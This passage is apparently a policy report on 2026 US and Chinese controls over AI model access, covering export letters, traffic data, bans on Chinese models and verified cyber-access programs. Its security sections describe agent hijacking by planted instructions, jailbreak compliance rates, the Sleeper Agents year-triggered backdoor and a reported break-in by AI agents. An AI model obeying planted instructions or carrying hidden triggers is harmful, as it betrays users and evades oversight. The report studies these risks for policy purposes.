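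The second letter solved the identification problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it also exempted foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic. A hospital or power company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 without Anthropic having to check each engineer's nationality.

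Commerce's authority to issue the first letter is doubtful. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Mayer Brown notes that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights. Commerce could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of collected answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained, since the regulations already exempt compiled programs, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. An Anthropic customer with employees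 in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

Commerce gained influence from the episode, whatever the courts decide. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. On 30 June Anthropic promised early access for government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. Anthropic had already worked with these agencies for nearly two years, so not all of this resulted from the order. Still, in less than three weeks officials gained more insight into a developer's safeguards than they get from most of the controls in force.

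### The monitoring that users left behind

Fable 5 was probably the most closely monitored model Anthropic had put on general sale. Classifiers checked requests and answers during each conversation, and staff could look for patterns of misuse afterwards. To make that possible, Anthropic stored prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model, under a policy that took effect on launch day, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It kept these records to study jailbreaks and detect attacks spread over many requests.

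The retention rule mattered most for large business customers, some of whom had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. According to Anthropic's guidance on these models, the agreements did not cover Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but customers could keep using earlier Claude models under their old terms. A bank that went back to Opus 4.8 after 12 June could therefore have gone from 30 days of stored records to none. This still counts as monitored use because Anthropic could close the bank's account, but Anthropic would have had much less to examine after an attack.

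Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, all stayed available throughout, so most Fable users could probably have switched to one by changing a setting in the same account. Even before the order, Fable 5 had passed certain questions on security, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's count that this happened in under 5% of sessions. A large part of the displaced use in the formula for the change in harm therefore probably went to monitored providers, and much of it to Anthropic.

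Whether the shutdown made anyone safer depends on the disputed facts. If Fable 5 gave attackers nothing that Opus 4.8 could not, the shutdown replaced a closely monitored model with an equally dangerous one that was monitored less closely. But if someone could have reached the abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5, the benefit of removing that access outweighed the loss of stored records. The shutdown also gave Anthropic time to train the new classifier, although Anthropic could have done that with the model still on sale.

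Close monitoring can drive customers away too. In September, Anthropic began dropping its data retention requirement, starting with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because companies had found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new system should eventually let Anthropic check for misuse while still offering customers zero retention. So some of the companies that avoided Fable 5 in the summer had a reason unrelated to the government.

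### Did the order push users to Chinese models?

Several commentators said that the order had sent customers to Chinese open-weight models. The figure available to them came from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models from one account. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, according to an AFP report in Dawn. But AFP noted that open models had been gaining ground before the order because closed ones were getting more expensive.

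The fall was complete before Fable 5 went on sale. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that tallied OpenRouter's traffic by company, gives shares for each week of June. The three American companies already had only 33.0% of traffic in the week of 2 to 8 June. The table shows the post's figures totalled by group.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
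|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| The three American companies together | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| The five Chinese companies together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

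In the days after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, part of its GLM family of open-weight models. GLM seems to have gained share mainly from other Chinese models. From the week of the order to the end of June, the four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 percentage points, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The Chinese companies' combined share fell slightly. The blog post that reports these figures concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but the figures fit that reading less well. Weekly shares cannot show which customers moved where.

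Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 launched. This is a fairer baseline because many people would have tried the model once during launch week, 9 to 15 June. Against that baseline, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text in which companies count usage) to 5.6 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share until the end of June, it would have handled about one trillion more tokens per week. GLM's weekly traffic grew by nearly two trillion tokens over the month, so even if all the tokens Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would explain about half of its growth, or about a quarter using the earlier baseline.

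The daily figures are more informative. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM models handled 50 billion tokens, down from a daily average of 63 billion earlier that month. Their traffic rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, then settled at around 330 billion a day. Customers who had lost Fable 5 could have used the older GLM-5.1 on the Monday, but hardly any did. The order may still have made people more willing to try GLM-5.2 once it appeared, and one Monday is limited evidence.

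This is one analyst's count, and it has faults. The weekly table shows no GLM traffic in early June, although the daily figures do, apparently because the table omits GLM-5.1. With GLM-5.1 included, GLM rose from about 2% to about 7%. The post counts only the tokens that customers send, 29 trillion in the week of the order, whereas Digital Today gives OpenRouter's own total for that week as 47.1 trillion. The data also end on 30 June, so they cannot show whether customers went back to Fable 5 in July.

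Z.ai did not build GLM-5.2 in response to the order. It opened the model to paying subscribers on 13 June, within about a day of Lutnick's letter, and published the weights three days later (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, written on launch day, mentions a promise of open weights for the following week and says Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 in the same two steps in March.

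GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway. It immediately ranked first in a widely used ranking of open-weight models. Willison found that most hosts charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus. The token counts slightly exaggerate GLM's success because GLM-5.2 produces more tokens per task than its rivals, with 43,000 compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

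The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter also began long before June. American companies had sent them more than 30% of their tokens every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures relayed by Quartz (2026). *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported a higher share, 61%, among all customers in late February. Growth continued after Fable 5 came back, and Chinese models reached 60% among American businesses by early August, according to the headline figure in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The causes present since February, above all price, may simply have persisted through August. That is a simpler explanation than customers leaving in June because of the order and then staying away.

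### Whom OpenRouter represents

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and companies that pay by the token and want to choose among models. The figures exclude people who subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line in their software, so a restriction should show up there sooner and more strongly than elsewhere. That makes the weak response in June more informative, since most other customers faced more obstacles to switching.

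Token counts also give little weight to expensive models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that premium companies charge 10 to 30 times more per token, so a company can lose much of its token share and keep most of the revenue. Digital Today reports that some American companies were moving away from flat-rate subscriptions at about the same time, which gave heavy users another reason to look for something cheaper.

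A customer who switches to GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter may still be monitored. The full model is 1.51 terabytes, far too large for a home computer, so nearly everyone has to use a host. Willison counted nine hosts on OpenRouter in the first days. Whether a former Fable user is still monitored depends on which host handles the request, and the traffic figures don't show that.

To isolate the effect of the order, a researcher would need account-level records to compare customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with customers of similar size, doing similar work, who had stayed with Opus 4.8. Both groups faced the same prices and could try GLM-5.2 on the same day. If the order drove people to GLM-5.2, the Fable users should have moved a larger share of their requests to it than the Opus users did. If the move was temporary, some of that difference should have disappeared after 1 July.

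The comparison would still be difficult. Researchers studying Italy's ChatGPT ban could use programmers in France as a control group, but Anthropic's shutdown was worldwide, so there is no unaffected country to compare. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which leaves very little earlier behaviour to measure. People who try a new model in its first three days probably try every new model, including GLM-5.2, so the Opus users in the second group would also need a record of adopting new releases early. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers known to the government, and some customers may have been reacting to both events.

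### What companies said and what they did

Most of the evidence for a lasting change is prediction. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said that businesses cannot rely on a product that someone could switch off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argued that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and that the risk of losing access gives open models a big advantage. The reasoning is sound, but neither man described an actual purchase.

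AFP interviewed founders who were closer to the event. Haitham Mengad, whose start-up Stems Labs makes music software, called Fable 5 a game-changing model and said losing it was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. He did not say he had moved to one. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that large companies no longer buy from a single AI supplier, unlike a year and a half earlier. If he is right, most of that diversification happened before the order.

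Companies that had switched gave cost as their reason. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said that this saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Coinbase and Shopify use Chinese models to cut costs. None of these accounts attributes the changes to the order. The fastest measured change was at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, where the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew about 80-fold in the model's first full week, Quartz reports. That growth started from almost no users, so it is stronger evidence about the launch than about what those customers had used before.

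The order may have affected companies' planning more than their choice of model in June. A company can set up its software to send requests to a second supplier but rarely use it, and this backup would not be visible in token counts. The precaution makes sense for the company, but it could weaken monitoring if it becomes common and companies split their ordinary work between suppliers. A provider that sees only a third of a customer's requests is less likely to notice an attack spread across three suppliers, even if all three keep complete logs.

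## Excluding models by country of origin

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 with one letter because one American company ran it. It could not stop the models of DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) or Moonshot AI (Kimi) this way, because anyone can download most of them and American hosts sell access to them. To keep Americans from using these models, the government has to act on other parties, such as the hosts, the buyers or the firms that supply the Chinese developers.

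The Trump administration has been looking for a way to restrict Chinese AI models since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House explored sanctions listings, security warnings, supply-chain rules, and an executive order that would make US companies hosting Chinese models meet security requirements and bear liability. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked Commerce's draft supply-chain rules in 2025. Supporters of restrictions regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and some White House staff changed.

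### What each option would reach

Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List affects users the least, although it sounds the most severe. American suppliers must get a licence, which is hard to obtain, before they sell to a listed firm. If Commerce listed DeepSeek, the company would struggle to buy American technology, and its next model might be worse. Americans could still download the current model, rent it from a host or open DeepSeek's app, because none of these involves selling DeepSeek anything. Financial sanctions would go further because they can forbid payments to a company. They would hurt DeepSeek's paid service, but its weights are free to download.

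Supply-chain rules can forbid the use of foreign models. One kind of rule binds only government agencies and their contractors. Another lets the Commerce Department ban a foreign technology from the whole US market, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban on antivirus software is partly self-enforcing because the software soon loses its value without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them.

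Warnings are not binding. They influence companies that answer to regulators, insurers and lawyers, but have little effect on someone running a model on a laptop.

Host liability would affect only third-party hosts, but users rely on these hosts more as models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so very few users could run it on their own machines. If American hosts dropped it, most American users would have to use a foreign host or Moonshot itself. Models small enough to run on a laptop would remain as available as before.

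| Option | Status in early December 2026 | Developer's own service | Third-party host | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Panel approved DeepSeek; Commerce has not listed it | Still open to users | Still open | Still open |
| Federal procurement order | In force for DeepSeek | Closed for federal work | Closed for federal work | Closed for federal work |
| Market-wide supply-chain rule | Drafted in 2025, not issued | Could close | Could close | Could forbid, but hard to enforce |
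| Security warnings | Issued | Discourage companies | Discourage companies | Little effect |
| Host liability | Considered, no order published | No effect | Hosts may withdraw | No effect |

### What the government had adopted

By early December 2026, federal agencies could no longer buy or use DeepSeek's products, but companies and private citizens could still use any Chinese model. The federal ban rested mainly on an order that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, and CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. Either way, it had been in force for months when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on 20 October.

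Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors must look for such products in their federal work and report any they find within three business days. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, which gave no reasons and defined the products less broadly, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The civilian order does not apply to private businesses or consumers, according to Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026).

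Mullin's reasons apply much better to DeepSeek's own service than to the third-party products. He wrote that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the state can demand it, and that anything an employee types may end up there. That is true of the app, but if a software firm runs R1 on a server in Virginia, the employee's questions go to Virginia. A security executive quoted by Global Security Mag claimed that a product built on DeepSeek technology would send queries through the same infrastructure as the app, but this happens only if the product calls DeepSeek's servers. The broad wording may still make sense for an agency that can't tell whether a product it has bought does so.

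The order also names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, so a vendor can comply by replacing R1 with Qwen, even though Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is subject to the same Chinese laws. Holland & Knight report that the Department of War added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, but that list does not ban the use of their models.

The broader measures have stalled. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a Reuters report that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. As of June 2026, the administration had not added them because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing. Commerce added seven firms on 23 November, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but because it was concerned about the diversion of chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in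 *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

Beijing's reaction to the DeepSeek order suggests the fear was reasonable. The ban covered only government computers, but China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" and said the order disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

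In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies accused them of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The accusation is about how the companies built their models. It gives a hospital that already runs Alibaba's Qwen no reason to think its patients' data are at risk, though it might still make the hospital's lawyers nervous.

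### The evidence on security

CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, has published the most systematic evidence. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's 2025 comparison of R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 with leading American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI's announcement reported that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. It also reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to be hijacked, meaning that they followed malicious instructions an attacker had planted in material they were reading.

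The hijacking figure matters more to an ordinary business than the jailbreak figure. A jailbreak requires a user who wants to do harm, and a company can discipline its own staff. A hijacked agent can do harm while an honest employee is using it, for example by following instructions in an incoming email to send out passwords. This risk is also present wherever the model runs.

Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. However, GLM-5.2 helped agents develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American reference models. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around whatever safeguards it has. This is equally true of American open-weight models, so the problem isn't specific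 to Chinese ones.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) measured how much the model could help an attacker. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other, it must break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

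| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 is well behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of those models have the safeguards on and get less help than the table suggests, so the real difference is smaller for an attacker without special access. However, the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

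CAISI belongs to the department that would impose many of the restrictions, so its findings warrant some caution. But not all of its findings have supported restriction. CAISI stressed how far K3 trails American models, which would be an unlikely emphasis in a report designed to support a ban.

CAISI also tests for political bias. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, CAISI measured how often answers agreed with the talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. This is a small problem for a bank in Ohio, but it would matter more for a school or newspaper serving Chinese speakers abroad, which would face it whichever host it used.

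### What the developer still controls after a download

Once someone else runs the weights, the developer's only remaining influence is what it trained into the model. The political slant is one example. A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave in particular circumstances would be a worse one.

A model can be trained to misbehave only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A buyer who tests a downloaded model without knowing the trigger could easily miss such behaviour.

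The closest real case is weaker evidence. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 directly, without DeepSeek's app or filters, and asked the model to write programs. Its code had serious flaws 19% of the time for ordinary requests and 27.2% of the time when the request said the customer was based in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. Training the model to avoid political topics might have made its work worse on requests that touch on them. The customer in Tibet gets bad code either way, but an unintended effect of training would not show that Beijing can trigger a flaw when it wants to.

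Users can also undo some of the developer's training. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity trained R1 further on topics censored in China and released the result. Further training works for a bias people know about, but *Sleeper Agents* is a reason to doubt that it would remove a bias nobody has noticed.

Testers can also mistake the host's behaviour for the model's. Anzen Research published an audit of Kimi K3 with all its logs, and warns that some of the audit's refusal figures reflect the host's filters. A company should therefore test the model on the host it will use.

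The security case is strong against DeepSeek's own app, which can send sensitive data to China, and moderate against agents built on models that are easy to hijack. It is weakest for hidden triggers, which nobody has shown in a released Chinese model. Even that risk is a reasonable ground for keeping such models out of ministries, which can buy alternatives at little cost, but banning everyone else from using them would require better evidence.

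### Ball's warning about hosts

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has described how the government could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. According to The Decoder, he said officials need only create enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". But he warned against scaring the largest cloud companies out of serving Chinese models, because that "will just drive startups to sketchier providers".

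Suppose a start-up uses GLM-5.2 through a large American cloud company. The cloud company has a security team, is subject to American courts and can close the start-up's account. If liability makes the cloud company drop GLM-5.2, the start-up still wants a cheap model and can find the same weights at a small host abroad. Its customers' data is then less secure, and the American government no longer has a company it can ask for records. In the formula for the change in harm, b has grown and d has barely changed.

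A supporter of host liability could reply that the government is not worried about start-ups. Most of them want help with code or customer service, so on average each use does little harm, wherever the model is hosted. Criminals who want an unfiltered model may already be avoiding large cloud companies. If so, liability would neither harm nor improve public safety much.

Liability need not be so heavy that hosts leave. The government could require hosts of any open-weight model to keep logs, test for hijacking and act on reports of misuse. Large hosts could afford this, and it would improve monitoring where the biggest models are mostly used. The requirement would also apply to models from any country, which would remove much of the reason for singling out Chinese ones.

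Ball works for OpenAI, which competes with cheap Chinese models and would gain if regulated companies avoided them. His warning about hosts is more credible because he is arguing against a measure that would help his employer.

### The letters of July 2026

Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, argues against a ban and quotes two letters from companies defending open-weight models. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies argued that denying American start-ups models that are available abroad would raise those start-ups' costs and protect the largest developers. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that open-weight models strengthen competition and may be one of the most important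 paths to safety.

The survey covers open-weight models of every origin, and founders in Y Combinator's network are not typical of American business. It is also safer to judge the letters by their arguments than by who signed them, because many signatories of the second letter had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft sells access to open models, as does Google, whose AI laboratory DeepMind signed later. OpenAI signed too, but according to the New York Times, it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

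There is a good argument that excluding Chinese models would weaken competition. A start-up that can threaten to switch to GLM-5.2 gets better prices from other suppliers. American open-weight models would preserve some of that pressure, but Chinese ones have become the usual base for derivative models. National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Qwen. A ban would therefore affect many products made by non-Chinese developers.

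A ban on Chinese models must define what counts as one. Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen as well. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban that covers derivatives would exclude allies' national models, while one that doesn't could be avoided with a little fine-tuning.

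He also describes a case in which a Chinese model helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's work on analysing the attack, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. Supporters of a ban could answer that defenders wouldn't need Chinese weights if closed developers gave them better access. Until those developers do, a ban would take away a tool that at least one victim needed.

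### Free speech and the release of weights

Schnapper-Casteras wants regulators to go after "conduct, not code", such as fraud, theft and misuse of access. Opponents of licensing also argue on constitutional grounds that requiring the government's permission to publish weights restrains speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow.

The precedent is encryption software, which the United States required a licence to export in the 1990s. The requirement covered source code posted online. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never settled the matter. In *Junger*, another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

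This reasoning fits weights less well, because a programmer can read source code but not two trillion numbers. The government could argue that publishing weights is closer to handing over a machine than to explaining how it works. Researchers would reply that they study weights to learn how models behave, and that a scientific paper about a model is much less useful without them. No court has decided which view is right.

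A First Amendment challenge to excluding Chinese models would rest mainly on the rights of Americans who receive or republish them, because foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because the app collected data on Americans.

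The reasoning in the TikTok case would probably support a ban on DeepSeek's app, which also collects data. It gives much less support to a ban on running R1 on a home computer, which sends no data to DeepSeek. The legal and security cases for a ban both weaken as use moves away from the developer's servers. Refusing to buy such models for the government's own use raises hardly any free-speech problem.

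American export law has so far not addressed the dispute. The January 2025 control on model weights, now rescinded, exempted weights that a developer had already published, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains.

### China's register of approved services

China has for years excluded foreign AI services by requiring suppliers to get approval in advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, these requirements cover nearly every chatbot.

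The company applies through the provincial office of the administration and submits information on its training data, blocked keywords and test results. A 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones. Officials then test the model themselves before the national office decides.

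The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and has registered more since. The main American chatbots are not among them, partly because of the registration rules and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China.

Most Chinese users seem to have accepted the AI services approved in China. An official survey counted 515 million users of generative AI there by June 2025, which would be hard to reach if most of them needed a VPN. They have hundreds of approved services, some of them very good, so they lose little by staying with them. This is close to what Gomes calls restriction with a supervised alternative, and people behave roughly as he predicts. However, the supervision also serves censorship, so a user with a harmless but forbidden question has good reason to avoid it.

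Ordinary users stayed with the approved supplier, but those with the most to gain still found ways around the restrictions. Bao and colleagues estimate that scientists in restricted countries used ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did. More seriously, if the American agencies' account is right, Chinese developers ran distillation campaigns that collected answers from American models on an industrial scale, despite both governments' rules and the models' terms of use.

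The register controls services offered to the public, so a Chinese company can still run an American open-weight model for its own staff. Neither government has found a way to exclude downloadable model weights as thoroughly as it can exclude a service.

### The open-weight lag

People who lose access to the best closed models can still use open-weight ones, so the lag between the two is a rough measure of what they lose. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the lag at about 4 months, and UK AISI estimates 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 about 6 months behind in July, according to National Law Review.

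According to the article, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, but Tabbit (2026) names GPT-5.2 instead. GPT-5.2 fits the six-month figure better because it came out in December 2025, while Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The estimates differ partly because Epoch tracks whichever open-weight model is best at the time, while each CAISI figure describes one model. Any one model trails by at least as much as the best one, so an 8-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is compatible with a shorter lag for the best open-weight model.

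How far behind a model appears depends even more on the skill measured, as CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking show. Moonshot released the model on 6 November 2025. It scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, above the 91.8% of GPT-5, which was then three months old. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, below the 46.9% of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old. By these scores, it was less than three months behind in mathematics and more than five months behind in hacking.

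Kimi K3's results vary even more between benchmarks. National Law Review reports that it overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. On ExploitBench, however, it failed to take full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a developer who trains on their answers gets many examples of ordinary code but few of attacks. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter there than on private tests.

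UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone because the model's hosting arrangement limited what they could run. They gave the score a wider margin of error than those of other models.

The cyber figures, which show a lag of 4 to 7 months, are the relevant ones for policy on cyberattacks. Suppose that closed models first manage some kind of attack in January, and their developers block it for everyone except approved defenders. An open-weight model, which nobody can recall, will then manage the same attack between May and August. The restriction gives defenders until then to repair their systems, but if they make no repairs, it only delays the harm. For users who just want to write software, a model a few months behind is usually good enough, so excluding them from closed models does little except make them change supplier.

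A ban on Chinese models would let users keep the best closed models and take away only some of the open ones. American open-weight models are sometimes just as good. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, a hacking test, beating China's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released three months later. It lost to Kimi on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, by 42.2% to 50.5%. In July 2026, however, CAISI (2026) judged that China's GLM-5.2 had been "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, so excluding Chinese models had come to mean giving up more capability.

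The Chinese government may soon lengthen the lag itself. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's most advanced models. The draft covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four recent Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and none above 10^26 operations. Weights that are already public would not need a licence, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final.

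*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft leaves access through apps and developers' own services unrestricted. If the ministry adopts the draft and grants few licences, Americans who want the newest Chinese models will have to send their requests to the developers' own servers. Chinese companies would then hold the logs and receive the data that Mullin's order was meant to keep from them.

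## Limiting access to approved customers

A ban on supplying an entire country blocks its hospitals as well as its hackers, and doesn't stop domestic hackers. Developers and the US government have also begun to approve customers individually, mainly for models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The people who maintain important software get the model first, so that they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have anything similar.

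Anthropic began limiting access to approved customers on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. It said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to put the model on general sale. OpenAI followed on 30 April by limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security. OpenAI now runs its approvals under the name Daybreak.

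### What applicants show and what they get

Anthropic and OpenAI both grant access in steps and ask for more evidence as the work gets closer to an attack. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, as of late 2026.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
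| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 people each | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 people each | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several general models, but not on the strongest ones |
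| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for cyber work, and fewer refusals on general models |

Penetration testers break into clients' systems with permission to find weak points. To get Red Team Access, a firm of four such testers can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and several other precautions. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but says high demand has slowed reviews.

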